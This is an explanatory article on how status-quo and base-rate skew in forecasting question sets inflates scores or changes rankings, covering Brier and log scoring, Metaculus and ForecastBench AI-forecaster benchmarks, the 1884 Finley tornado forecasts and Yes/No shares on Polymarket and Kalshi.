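# Status-quo and base-rate bias in forecasting question sets

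## How forecasting questions are asked, settled and scored

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events, such as elections, wars or product launches, and checking them against what happens. Since 2024 several organisations have run standing contests for AI forecasters, often with people answering the same questions. Each contest has a question set, which the organisers use to score and compare participants. Many of the questions are binary, meaning the only possible answers are Yes and No. Many also close within weeks or months, with little having changed, so a forecaster who seldom expects change may score well without much judgement.

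### From a vague worry to a settled question

In Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks readers for questions like "Will Congress' approval rating be above 40% on December 1, 2026?" rather than "Will Congress do a good job?" A better version also names the poll tracker that will be used to settle the question. Drafting a question consists mostly of ruling out competing interpretations in this way. According to FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, "Will Waymo expand to London?" has no answer as written because "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart.

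Suppose the Congress question goes to Metaculus, an online platform that collects and combines probability forecasts. Any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators select and edit the proposals. The Metaculus approval checklist calls for absolute dates and about a hundred words of context. The question then gets an open date, when forecasting starts; a close date, after which nobody can change a forecast; and an expected resolution date, when the question is due to be settled. A forecast's horizon is the time between the forecast and the expected resolution date, so a forecaster who enters 10% on 1 September is working at a horizon of three months.

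Resolving a question means settling it officially once the outcome is known. Metaculus administrators can resolve a question as Yes, No, Ambiguous (nobody can establish what happened) or Annulled (the facts are clear, but the wording does not cover them or one of the question's assumptions has failed). They resolved a question about Russian troops entering Kyiv in 2022 as Ambiguous because there was no clear evidence of whether enough soldiers had entered. Ambiguous and Annulled questions do not count towards forecasters' scores.

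Scoring is complicated by timing, because a question often can't resolve No at the same times it can resolve Yes. "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve Yes on any day before then, but can resolve No only when 2030 comes. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question. Without a correction, a forecaster could exploit the difference in timing by entering nearly 100% early, when only a Yes can end the question, and a lower number later. Metaculus therefore counts the score as zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close. In its contests for AI systems, it mostly uses spot scores instead, which count only the forecast in place at one set time.

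### What a 10% forecast earns

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. It doesn't depend on confidence, so forecasts of 10% and 49% on the same question score the same.

The Brier score is the average of (f − o)² over all questions, where f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The logarithmic (log) score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A perfect score is 0, all others are negative, and a forecast of 0% on something that then happens scores minus infinity. The log score heavily penalizes extreme forecasts that turn out wrong. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if not. Metaculus limits this penalty by accepting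 only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on binary questions. It also rescales the log score into a Baseline score, on which a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one 100.

The 10% forecast on Congress would earn the following. The last three measures in the table need some explanation, which comes below it.

| Measure | Resolves No | Resolves Yes | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right | wrong | – |
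| Brier score | 0.01 | 0.81 | lower |
| Log score | −0.11 | −2.30 | higher |
| Baseline score | +85 | −232 | higher |
| Skill score, against a constant 50% | 0.96 | −2.24 | higher |
| Peer score, against one other forecaster at 20% | +12 | −69 | higher |
| Brier Index, on this question alone | 90 | 10 | higher |

A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the true chance of an event is 10%, a forecast of 10% is right but will still score badly one time in ten. The Brier and log scores allow for this because they are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they really believe. Some plausible rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will show a six, under a naive rule that awards the probability placed on the correct outcome. The honest answer, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average,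 while 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

A skill score is the share of a reference forecaster's error that a forecaster removes, calculated as 1 − (own score / reference score). It depends heavily on the choice of reference. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten questions, and one resolves Yes. The average Brier score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. The skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64 against a constant forecaster (a rule that gives every question the same probability) set at 50%, but zero against one set at 10%, which makes identical forecasts.

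Metaculus's peer score compares a forecaster with the other participants on the same question. It is the average difference between the forecaster's log score and each of theirs, multiplied by 100. The peer scores on a question add up to zero. When everyone finds a question easy, their log scores are similar, so their peer scores are close to zero even if their log scores are high.

The Brier Index is the headline score on ForecastBench, one of the main benchmarks for AI forecasters. For a Brier score B, the Index is 100 × (1 − √B). Perfect forecasts score 100, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The average Brier score of 0.09 above becomes an Index of 70, which is what a forecaster would get by giving 70% to everything that happened and 30% to everything that did not. It is not the percentage of forecasts that were right.

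The Index can reward forecasters for giving rare events a 0% chance. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first presented it as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, but withdrew the claim in an addendum of March 2026. On a single question, the Index reduces to the distance between forecast and outcome. If the true chance is p, a forecast of f has an expected distance of p + f(1 − 2p), which is smallest at f = 0 for any p below one half. A forecaster who thinks an event has less than an even chance therefore expects to score best by forecasting 0%. In the ten-question example, averaging the Index question by question would give 82 to the forecaster who said 10% throughout and 90 to one who said 0% throughout. ForecastBench's organisers avoid this by averaging the Brier scores first and converting once at the end, which gives 70 and 68. The Index then ranks forecasters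 exactly as the Brier score does. In theory, forecasters still have some incentive to shade their forecasts, but Kučinskas and colleagues found that with as few as ten independent questions the best forecast was very close to the honest one.

### "No" is not the same as "unchanged"

The base rate is the share of questions of a given kind that resolve Yes. The status-quo outcome is that the present state of affairs continues. People often treat a low base rate and the persistence of the status quo as the same thing, because many questions take the form "Will X happen by date Y?", where No means that nothing changed.

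The status-quo outcome can resolve either Yes or No, depending on how a question is worded. If a minister stays in office through 1 December, "Will the minister resign before 1 December?" resolves No, and "Will the minister still be in office on 1 December?" resolves Yes. A constant forecaster that always gives 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0 on the first question and the worst possible score, 1, on the second. A no-change forecaster, which always forecasts the status-quo outcome, gives 0% on the first and 100% on the second, and scores 0 on both. Some real questions are also worded so that No means change. Metaculus once asked whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021, and the question resolved No because the rate fell below 5%.

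An even split between Yes and No answers is weak evidence that a question set is free of status-quo bias. Suppose a set has 100 questions, each about a different minister, and 90 ministers stay in office while 10 resign. If half the questions about each group ask whether the minister will resign and the other half ask whether the minister will still be in office, 50 questions resolve Yes. A forecaster who always predicts no change is still right on 90 of the 100.

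Some questions have no status-quo outcome, such as which of two teams will win a match or whether a share price will end the week higher or lower. Others lean towards No because a Yes is hard to prove. Metaculus notes that No is more likely when the burden of proof for an event is high, or when finding out that it occurred takes a lot of research. In those cases, the event may have happened without anyone finding the proof.

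### Where AI forecasters are compared

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, introduced the benchmark of that name, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. All its questions concern events still in the future when the forecasts come in, so no model can have seen the answers in training. It has two types of question:

- Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Each gets one forecast.
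- Dataset questions come from templates that software fills from regularly updated data series, among them conflict records, US economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over the current month's value. Each gets up to eight forecasts, at horizons from seven days to ten years.

Under the original design, a market question that was still open counted provisionally, with the platform's latest crowd forecast standing in for the outcome.

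*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of the benchmark's code and data, describes the current format. Each round has 500 questions, half market questions and half dataset questions. Forecasters on the main board can see the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The overall score is the mean of the difficulty-adjusted market and dataset scores, so a few dozen resolved market questions can count as much as several hundred dataset questions.

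Metaculus began running bot tournaments in 2024 and renamed the programme FutureEval in early 2026. Metaculus describes three parts. For the model leaderboard, it runs the major AI models with one fixed prompt on most of the platform's open questions. Outside developers enter their own systems in the bot tournaments. The human baselines come from the site's community and a paid group of Pro Forecasters. The main tournament takes place three times a year with 300 to 500 questions, as Metaculus (2026) announced for the summer season. A smaller series, MiniBench, has about 60 automatically written questions over two weeks.

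FutureEval also uses numeric and multiple-choice questions, on which "No" is not an available answer. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus had ten Pros forecast 99 of the 297 scored questions, and 63 of the 99 were binary. The first tournaments used only binary questions. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* explains that the organisers turned each numeric question into several binary ones with different thresholds, such as whether US GDP would be above 2% and whether it would be above 4%. One published figure then settles several questions at once, and a question with a threshold far above the expected figure will probably resolve No.

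Metaculus estimates FutureEval's published "skill score" from head-to-head peer scores and sets GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, at zero, so this score differs from the quantity defined above. Metaculus's own bots lean towards no change partly because of their prompt for binary questions. Metaculus has them write down the status-quo outcome before answering, then reminds them that good forecasters give that outcome extra weight because "the world changes slowly most of the time".

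The Metaculus Cup is a contest for people, but Metaculus also enters bots in it. According to Metaculus, it runs three times a year for four months at a time, with about four new questions a week on current events and a $5,000 prize pool.

On real-money markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy or sell contracts when they think the price is too low or too high, rather than submitting probabilities. If a contract pays $1 on Yes and trades at 10 cents, the market's implied probability of Yes is roughly 10%. Ignoring fees, a trader who bets on No at 90 cents gains 10 cents if the status quo holds and loses the 90 cents if it changes. Betting on the status quo therefore makes money on average only when its price is lower than its actual probability.

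Two groups of forecasters serve as the human benchmark. Superforecasters are named after the top performers in the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a US government forecasting competition of the 2010s. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), the project selected its most accurate participants using questions with horizons of a few weeks to several months. ForecastBench's superforecaster score comes from 39 people who forecast once, in July 2024; the Institute has announced a new round for autumn 2026. Metaculus selects its own Pro Forecasters and says that each has forecast on at least 176 resolved questions and has ranked, by its estimate, in the top 0.1% on the site. Both groups qualified through their scores on earlier question sets, which had their own mix of outcomes.

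### Level and order

Critics of skewed question sets often make two complaints together. They say the skew makes forecasters look more skilled than they are, since a good Brier score, a high accuracy or an Index well above 50 may reflect little more than questions that were easy for anyone who expected nothing to happen. They also say it changes the rankings, placing some forecasters above others who would beat them on a different mix of questions.

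A question set made up mostly of quiet questions can make forecasters look better with or without changing their ranking. Suppose forecaster A has a Brier score of 0.02 on quiet questions and 0.24 on contested ones, while forecaster B has 0.04 and 0.18. On a set that is nine-tenths quiet, A leads with 0.042 to B's 0.054. On an even mix, both scores are much worse and B leads with 0.11 to A's 0.13. But if B scored 0.01 on quiet questions, B would lead on every mix, and a mostly quiet set would improve both scores without changing the ranking. A comparison with trivial forecasters is enough to test whether the mix makes scores look better. Testing whether it changes the ranking requires scores for the same forecasters on different kinds of question, and the ranking can change only if different forecasters do better on different kinds.

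## What scoring rules pay for predicting no change

Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability p to every question in a set, and a share b of the questions resolve Yes. Each Yes costs the forecaster (1 − p)² and each No costs p², so the average Brier score is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²

This multiplies out to p² − 2bp + b, which is the same as

b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

The first part depends only on the questions. The second part is the penalty for forecasting a constant other than the base rate, and it is zero when p = b. The best constant forecaster therefore scores b(1 − b), which is 0.25 on an evenly split set and falls towards zero as Yes answers become rarer.

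| Base rate | Always 0% | Always 50% | Always the base rate | Accuracy of always 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27% | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.197 | 73% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 90% |

A constant forecast of 0% gets a Brier score of 1 on every question that resolves Yes and 0 on every No, so its average score equals the base rate, b. It beats a constant 50%, which always scores 0.25, only when fewer than a quarter of the questions resolve Yes. With a base rate of 27%, someone who always says 0% is right on 73% of the questions but has a worse Brier score than someone who always says 50%.

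A forecaster who hedges slightly, by giving every question a 10% chance of change, gets a better Brier score than one who always answers 50%, as long as the base rate of change is below 30%. This is because the constant forecast closer to the base rate always scores better. At a base rate of 27%, a constant 10% scores 0.226 and a constant 50% scores 0.25, where lower is better.

The log score penalizes a near-zero forecast much more heavily than the Brier score does when the event happens. Even with Metaculus's floor of 0.1%, a forecaster who always enters the minimum beats a constant 50% under the log score only if the base rate is below about 10%. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who always enters 0% beats a constant 50% if the base rate is below 25%. Both rules still reward expecting little change in a set where little changes, provided the forecaster leaves some probability for change.

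The Brier formula applies to a no-change forecaster if the share of questions on which the status quo changes replaces the base rate. In the earlier example of 100 ministers, 10 resigned, but the wording made half the questions resolve Yes. No constant forecaster can score better than 0.25 on that set. A no-change forecaster scores 0.10, and one who puts a 10% chance on change on every question scores 0.09.

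In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) analysed questions from a US intelligence forecasting tournament. The base rate of "alternative A" means little if A is just whichever answer the organisers listed first. They discuss recoding the answers as "status quo maintained" and "status quo overturned", but this is only a partial fix because many questions about continuous quantities have no obvious status quo. In their own analysis, they averaged over random relabellings of the answers. On binary questions, this pushes the base rate towards 50%, so a forecaster who always predicts the base rate scores about 0.25, however rarely anything changes.

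### "Never a tornado"

Meteorologists were arguing about this problem in the 1880s. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued forecasts, usually twice a day, of whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
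| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time without studying the weather. Gilbert thought Finley was wrong to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare.

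Finley's forecasts did contain information. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.9% of his other forecasts. His accuracy score barely reflects this because accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally bad. Briggs and Ruppert show in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations* that the best naive forecast depends on how bad each kind of error is as well as on the base rate. Always forecasting "no tornado" misses all 51 tornadoes. Finley missed 23 and raised 72 false alarms, so his forecasts are better if a missed tornado is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

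Finley still does worse than "never" on the Brier score if his forecasts are entered as 100% and 0%, scoring 0.034 against 0.018. If he had instead given a probability of 28% with each warning and 0.9% otherwise, he would have scored 0.0153, better than both "never" and a constant forecast at the base rate of 1.8%, which scores 0.0179. He couldn't have known those exact frequencies in advance, but the calculation shows how much having to answer yes or no hurt his score. His accuracy with these probabilities would have been 98.2%, the same as "never", because both are below 50% and would count as a "no".

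Gilbert and others proposed measures that subtract the successes a forecaster would get by chance. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, reports that Finley did 36% better than chance on one of these measures. Always forecasting no tornado scores zero on the same measure.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle objected that Finley's error was to average the success rates of unlike kinds of prediction, and that subtracting chance from such an average only made its worthlessness "less apparent". Murphy also describes an 1891 complaint by H. H. Clayton, who observed that success rates are higher in settled weather than in changeable weather. Two forecasters with the same percentage may therefore have faced very different tasks.

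### Skill compared with what?

CAWCR's *Forecast Verification* lists random chance, persistence and climatology as the usual reference forecasts for skill scores in meteorology. Persistence is a no-change forecast, and climatology is a forecast of the long-run base rate.

AI forecasters' scores are often compared with the score for a constant forecast of 50%. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported ForecastBench scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model on the leaderboard at the time. They noted that always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so the superforecasters had achieved 68% of the possible improvement over that baseline and GPT-4.5 had achieved 60%.

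The same two scores give quite different skill scores against other references. The random forecaster in the table below picks a probability between 0% and 100% at random each time and scores about 0.333 on average. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a proposal for another AI forecasting benchmark, lists this figure among its reference points. The last two rows are hypothetical and show what the skill scores would be if the reference were a constant forecaster on a set with a base rate of 20% or 10%.

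| Reference | Its Brier score | Skill at 0.081 | Skill at 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random probabilities | 0.333 | 76% | 70% |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 68% | 60% |
| Base rate of 20% (hypothetical) | 0.16 | 49% | 37% |
| Base rate of 10% (hypothetical) | 0.09 | 10% | −12% |

The hypothetical rows only illustrate the arithmetic, since ForecastBench had already adjusted both scores for question difficulty. But they show that readers can't treat "68% of the possible improvement" as a measure of judgement without knowing how well a constant forecaster would have done, because part of the 68% may come from noticing that most questions resolve No.

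The choice of reference doesn't change the forecasters' ranking, because every score is divided by the same number. But a tougher reference lowers everyone's skill score and widens the gaps between forecasters. Superforecasters lead by 8 percentage points when the reference is a constant 50% and by about 12 when it is the hypothetical 20% base rate.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six AI models the wording of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without web search or market prices. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after mid-2025, a constant forecast of the base rate scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is 23% to 27% better than a constant 50% but only 11% to 15% better than the base rate. Li and colleagues call the improvement over the base rate statistically significant but practically marginal. Qwen 7B, a small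 model from 2024, scored 0.234, so it shows skill relative to a constant 50% but not relative to the base rate.

A base rate calculated from the questions themselves gives the reference forecaster the benefit of hindsight, because nobody knew that rate when the forecasts were due. The advantage is negligible with 1,500 questions, but with ten independent questions it lowers the reference's expected score by a tenth and makes real forecasters look less skilled than they are.

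Skill scores also can't put different question sets on a common scale. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares forecasting rain in a wet place and a dry one. The baseline score, b(1 − b), is 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. Dividing by these baselines stretches the differences between forecasters by different amounts, so an improvement of 0.02 adds 8 percentage points of skill in the wet place and 22 in the dry one. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events happen at different rates.

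He also warns that dividing a forecaster's score by that of a reference forecast other than 50% can make a proper score improper. Suppose organisers calculated a skill score for each question separately, using a constant 10% forecast as the reference. The reference scores 0.81 on a Yes and 0.01 on a No, so the forecaster's squared error counts 81 times as much when the answer is No. Someone who believed an event had a 30% chance would get the best expected score by reporting about 0.5%. A scoring rule meant to correct for questions where change is unlikely would therefore reward forecasters for understating the chance of change. Averaging the forecaster's and the reference's scores over many questions before dividing removes most of this incentive.

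Some scores called "skill scores" don't use a reference forecaster. *FutureSim* (2026), a test of AI agents on replayed news events, defines its "Brier skill score" as 1 minus the sum of the squared errors over the possible answers. An agent that abstains scores zero, and a score of zero doesn't indicate whether an agent did better than a base rate.

### Skill from mixing unlike questions

A single base rate for the whole set can also be too weak a reference. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where the temperature varies at random from day to day. A forecaster can know each island's usual range of temperatures but nothing more about tomorrow. The event to forecast was a temperature above zero. They made one island warmer and the other colder, simulated 40,000 days of weather and forecasts for each, and pooled the results. The measured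 skill should have been zero, but it rose steadily as the islands' climates moved apart.

Suppose the temperature is above zero on 90% of days on the warm island and 10% of days on the cold one. A forecaster who gives exactly these probabilities scores 0.09 on both islands. Forecasting the pooled base rate of 50% scores 0.25, so the forecaster appears to have a skill of 64% relative to it, but has zero skill relative to each island's own base rate.

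Forecasting questions can be mixed in the same way. One ForecastBench question asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later, so the status-quo answer was Yes. Other questions ask whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline, and their status-quo answer is No. If the status quo holds nine times in ten for both kinds, a forecaster who knows only which answer means "no change" can get the same 64%.

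Whether that skill is false depends on what the contest is meant to reward. Everyone on the warm island knows that it is warm, but nobody publishes the rate at which ministers resign or ceasefires collapse, so finding a sensible base rate for a new question is part of a forecaster's job. Scoring against a pooled reference rewards that work, while scoring against a separate reference for each kind of question rewards only the ability to tell, for example, which ministers will resign. Both skills are worth measuring, but a single pooled score doesn't show how much of each a forecaster has.

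The effect can be large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of US rainfall forecasts with the equitable threat score. When they pooled the whole country, the score was about 0.415. They then sorted places into six groups by how often rainfall reached the threshold being forecast, and the average of the groups' scores for the same forecasts was about 0.28.

Pooling also gives some questions more influence than others. In a second experiment, Hamill and Juras put useless forecasts on one island and very good ones on the other. When the event was about equally rare on both, the combined equitable threat score was 0.19, roughly halfway between the islands' separate scores. They then made the event more common on the island with good forecasts, so that it happened 26% of the time there and 2% of the time on the other. The combined score rose to 0.50, close to the 0.53 for the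 island with good forecasts, even though half the forecasts came from the other island.

Their preferred remedy is to score each group separately, then average the skill scores if a single number is necessary. Another is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as the temperature exceeding the local median. Both require enough data to estimate each group's base rate, which is harder to do with a few hundred questions about politics than with decades of rainfall records.

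### When the order changes

So far, the composition of a question set has mostly affected how good scores look. Its effect on rankings is more limited when everyone answers the same questions. MacKay sets out the standard decomposition of the Brier score, here with lower scores better:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + miscalibration − resolution

Miscalibration is how far the forecaster's probabilities are from how often the events actually happened. Resolution is how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The first term, b(1 − b), is the same for everyone on a shared question set, so it cancels out when comparing two forecasters.

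Questions on which everyone makes the same good forecast shrink the gaps between forecasters' average scores without changing their ranking. If one forecaster leads another by 0.04 on change-prone questions and they give identical answers on quiet ones, the lead is 0.004 on a set that is 90% quiet. The smaller gap is about as easy to distinguish from luck as before, since identical forecasts add no noise to the difference. However, only 50 questions in such a set of 500 help distinguish the two forecasters.

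As in the earlier example, the order of two forecasters can change with the mix of questions if each is better on a different stratum (a group of questions with a shared feature known in advance). Suppose forecaster A now scores 0.03 on quiet questions and 0.24 on change-prone ones, while B scores 0.05 and 0.20. Lower scores are better, so A beats B by 0.02 on each quiet question and trails by 0.04 on each change-prone one. A therefore leads overall only if quiet questions outnumber change-prone ones by more than two to one.

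| Share of quiet questions | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.135 | 0.125 | B |
| 67% (two thirds) | 0.100 | 0.100 | tie |
| 80% | 0.072 | 0.080 | A |
| 90% | 0.051 | 0.065 | A |

A could do this well with little judgement. If 3% of the quiet questions and 40% of the change-prone ones end in change, a forecaster who gives every question its group's rate would score about 0.03 on the first group and 0.24 on the second. B can identify some changes in advance but is too ready to expect change on the quiet questions. Each ranking is correct for its own mix of questions, but B is still the better choice for someone who wants a forecaster for crises.

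Averaging skill scores across strata, as Hamill and Juras suggest, can also change the ranking, because dividing by a small reference score gives a stratum extra weight. Suppose the base rates are 5% on the quiet questions and 50% on the change-prone ones, so the reference scores are 0.0475 and 0.25. A's skill is then 37% and 4%, averaging 20%, and B's is −5% and 20%, averaging 7%. A leads on an even mix, although B has the better average Brier score. Separate scores for each stratum are informative, but combining them always requires choosing how to weight them.

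A forecaster who is better on every type of question can still get a worse average score than one who answered a different mix. A third forecaster, C, might score 0.02 on quiet questions and 0.20 on change-prone ones, beating A on both. If C answers an even mix and A answers a set that is 90% quiet, C's average is 0.11, worse than A's 0.051. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Contests that compare forecasters from different months need some estimate of how hard each question was.

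Changing the measure can also reverse the ranking. Finley's forecasts score worse than "never" on accuracy but better on the chance-corrected measures. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy as a sanity check but say it should never be the main measure on binary questions.

### Luck and rare events

A no-change forecaster can also finish first by luck, and this is more likely when events are rare. Suppose every event in a set has an independent 5% chance, and one forecaster says 5% each time while another says 0%. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.0475 against 0.05, but the second scores better whenever fewer than 2.5% of the events happen. With ten questions, this requires that no events happen, which has a 60% chance. The second forecaster's chance of scoring better falls to 36% with 20 questions and 12%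 with 100.

The Brier score is still proper here because it rewards honesty on average, but a prize for first place does not. MacKay points out that competitors near the top late in a tournament have a reason to make forecasts bolder than their actual beliefs. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning instead of the chance of being right on each question. In a small set of quiet questions, rounding every unlikely event down to 0% is a low-risk gamble of this kind.

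The Brier score gives little credit for skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues show this with a set of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who gives the base rate for every question scores 0.25 on the coin flips and 0.0475 on the rare events.

| Forecaster | Coin-flip questions | Rare-event questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the base rate throughout | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
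| Predicts every rare event perfectly | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Is somewhat better than chance on coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

A forecaster who predicted every rare event with no false alarms would score worse than one who knew nothing about them but had a moderate edge on the coin flips. The log score makes the gap smaller but doesn't change the ranking. If the forecaster with the edge gives well-calibrated probabilities of 82% or 18% on the coin flips, the average log scores are −0.335 for that forecaster and −0.347 for the one who predicted every rare event.

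This partly offsets the effect of a skewed set on the rankings. On a set with 90% rare-event questions and 10% coin flips, the coin flips account for 37% of the base-rate forecaster's error, and so for 37% of the possible improvement. The few contested questions can therefore decide the ranking even when they are far outnumbered. But the same property makes the Brier score a poor way to find people who can foresee unlikely upheavals, because even perfect foresight of them improves the score so little.

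A different problem with calibration is that a forecaster can achieve it by knowing only the base rate. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question about whether each one will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the 100 succeeds. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true and none of the 0.5% forecasts did. But the second set of forecasts is more useful to anyone who wants to know who will be pope, and it also does better under proper scoring rules, with a Brier score of 0.0085 against 0.0099 and a log score of −0.032 against −0.056.

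## What question sets contain and how they resolve

A forecaster who never expects change scores well only if change is rare in the question set. In counts from Polymarket and Kalshi, roughly 60% to 75% of questions resolved No. These counts leave out many questions, and a No often doesn't mean that nothing changed.

### Counts of Yes and No

The exchanges call each tradable question a market. An unofficial copy of Polymarket's accuracy page lists 73.8% of the exchange's resolved markets as No and 26.2% as Yes. It omits the number of markets and the dates they cover, and the missing dates are a serious gap because Polymarket's mix of questions changes quickly. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers 435,672 markets that settled between January 2021 and March 2026. In one year of that period, the number of new sports markets grew by 1,359%, so a No share from before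 the sports boom would come from a very different set of questions.

*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) uses records from the Kalshi exchange from July 2021 to March 2026 to compare "single-name" markets, which concern one company or person, with "broad-based" markets on asset prices, share indices and economic statistics. Of the 14,988 settled single-name markets, 69.1% resolved No, compared with 61.6% of the 460,658 settled broad-based markets. The paper's text describes these figures as averages over trades, but the note to its table implies that each market counts once. Weighting markets by trading volume lowers the No shares slightly, to 67.5% and 60.9%.

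About 62% of the markets in Bartlett and O'Hara's two groups resolved No, but these groups cover only part of Kalshi. Kalshi had 7.36 million markets with at least one trade, and 87% of them were parlays, which pay out only if several things all happen. The two groups make up just under half of the other 979,000, and the rest are mainly about sports, weather, entertainment and politics. Including the parlays would probably raise the No share a great deal, since three independent events with even odds all happen only one time in eight.

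In Li and colleagues' Polymarket study, a constant base-rate forecast had a Brier score of 0.216 on the later questions. Such a forecast scores b(1 − b), where b is the share of questions that resolved Yes, so b was either 32% or 68%. If Yes was the rarer answer, as it is on Polymarket generally, about 68% of the later questions resolved No.

| Questions | Period | Number | Resolved No |
|---|---|---|---|
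| Polymarket, resolved markets | not given | not given | 73.8% |
| Polymarket, Li and colleagues' later questions | after mid-2025 | about 1,500 | about 68% (implied) |
| Kalshi, single-name | July 2021 to March 2026 | 14,988 | 69.1% |
| Kalshi, broad-based | July 2021 to March 2026 | 460,658 | 61.6% |

Applying these shares to Metaculus or Manifold would be a mistake, because people there don't trade for real money and the mix of questions is different.

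These counts don't measure how often the status quo held. About 59% of Kalshi's single-name markets are about rankings or subscriber numbers on services such as Spotify, Netflix and the app stores. Another 35% are about what someone will say in a speech, press conference or earnings call. Only 13 of the 15,516 are about whether a chief executive will leave. A No on these markets usually means that a song missed a place in the rankings or a speaker didn't use a certain word, and neither outcome continues the status quo in any useful sense.

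Not all the No answers were easy to predict. In February 2026, Kalshi's market on whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend the Super Bowl opened at roughly 77 cents and stayed near that level until game day, when the price collapsed. Bartlett and O'Hara found that, in single-name markets priced between 30 and 70 cents, only about 28% of trading by value was in markets that later resolved Yes, compared with about half in broad-based markets. Traders in single-name markets tend to overpay for Yes, which is one reason someone might build a bot that always buys No.

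### Short deadlines

Suppose an event happens at an average rate of λ times a year, and the rate stays constant. To find the chance that it happens within T years, divide the period into n short intervals. The chance that it doesn't happen in any one interval is about 1 − λT/n, so the chance that it never happens is about (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT). The chance of a Yes on "Will it happen within T years?" is therefore

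1 − exp(−λT)

The table applies this to the eight horizons that ForecastBench uses for dataset questions. On average, an event with λ = 0.3 happens about once every three years, and one with λ = 0.05 once every twenty.

| Horizon | Chance of Yes at λ = 0.3 | Chance of Yes at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 30 days | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 90 days | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| 180 days | 13.8% | 2.4% |
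| 1 year | 26% | 4.9% |
| 3 years | 59% | 14% |
| 5 years | 78% | 22% |
| 10 years | 95% | 39% |

If an event occurs at a constant rate λ, the chance that it happens within a short time T is close to λT, so halving the time roughly halves the chance that the question resolves Yes. An upheaval that is almost certain within ten years can still have only a 0.6% chance of happening this week.

The same calculation applies to questions about whether something will last, with Yes and No swapped. If a minister's chance of leaving office follows the λ = 0.3 column, "Will the minister still be in office?" has a 99.4% chance of resolving Yes after a week and a 5% chance after ten years. Short deadlines therefore make the status quo outcome more likely, and that outcome is No only when the question asks about a change.

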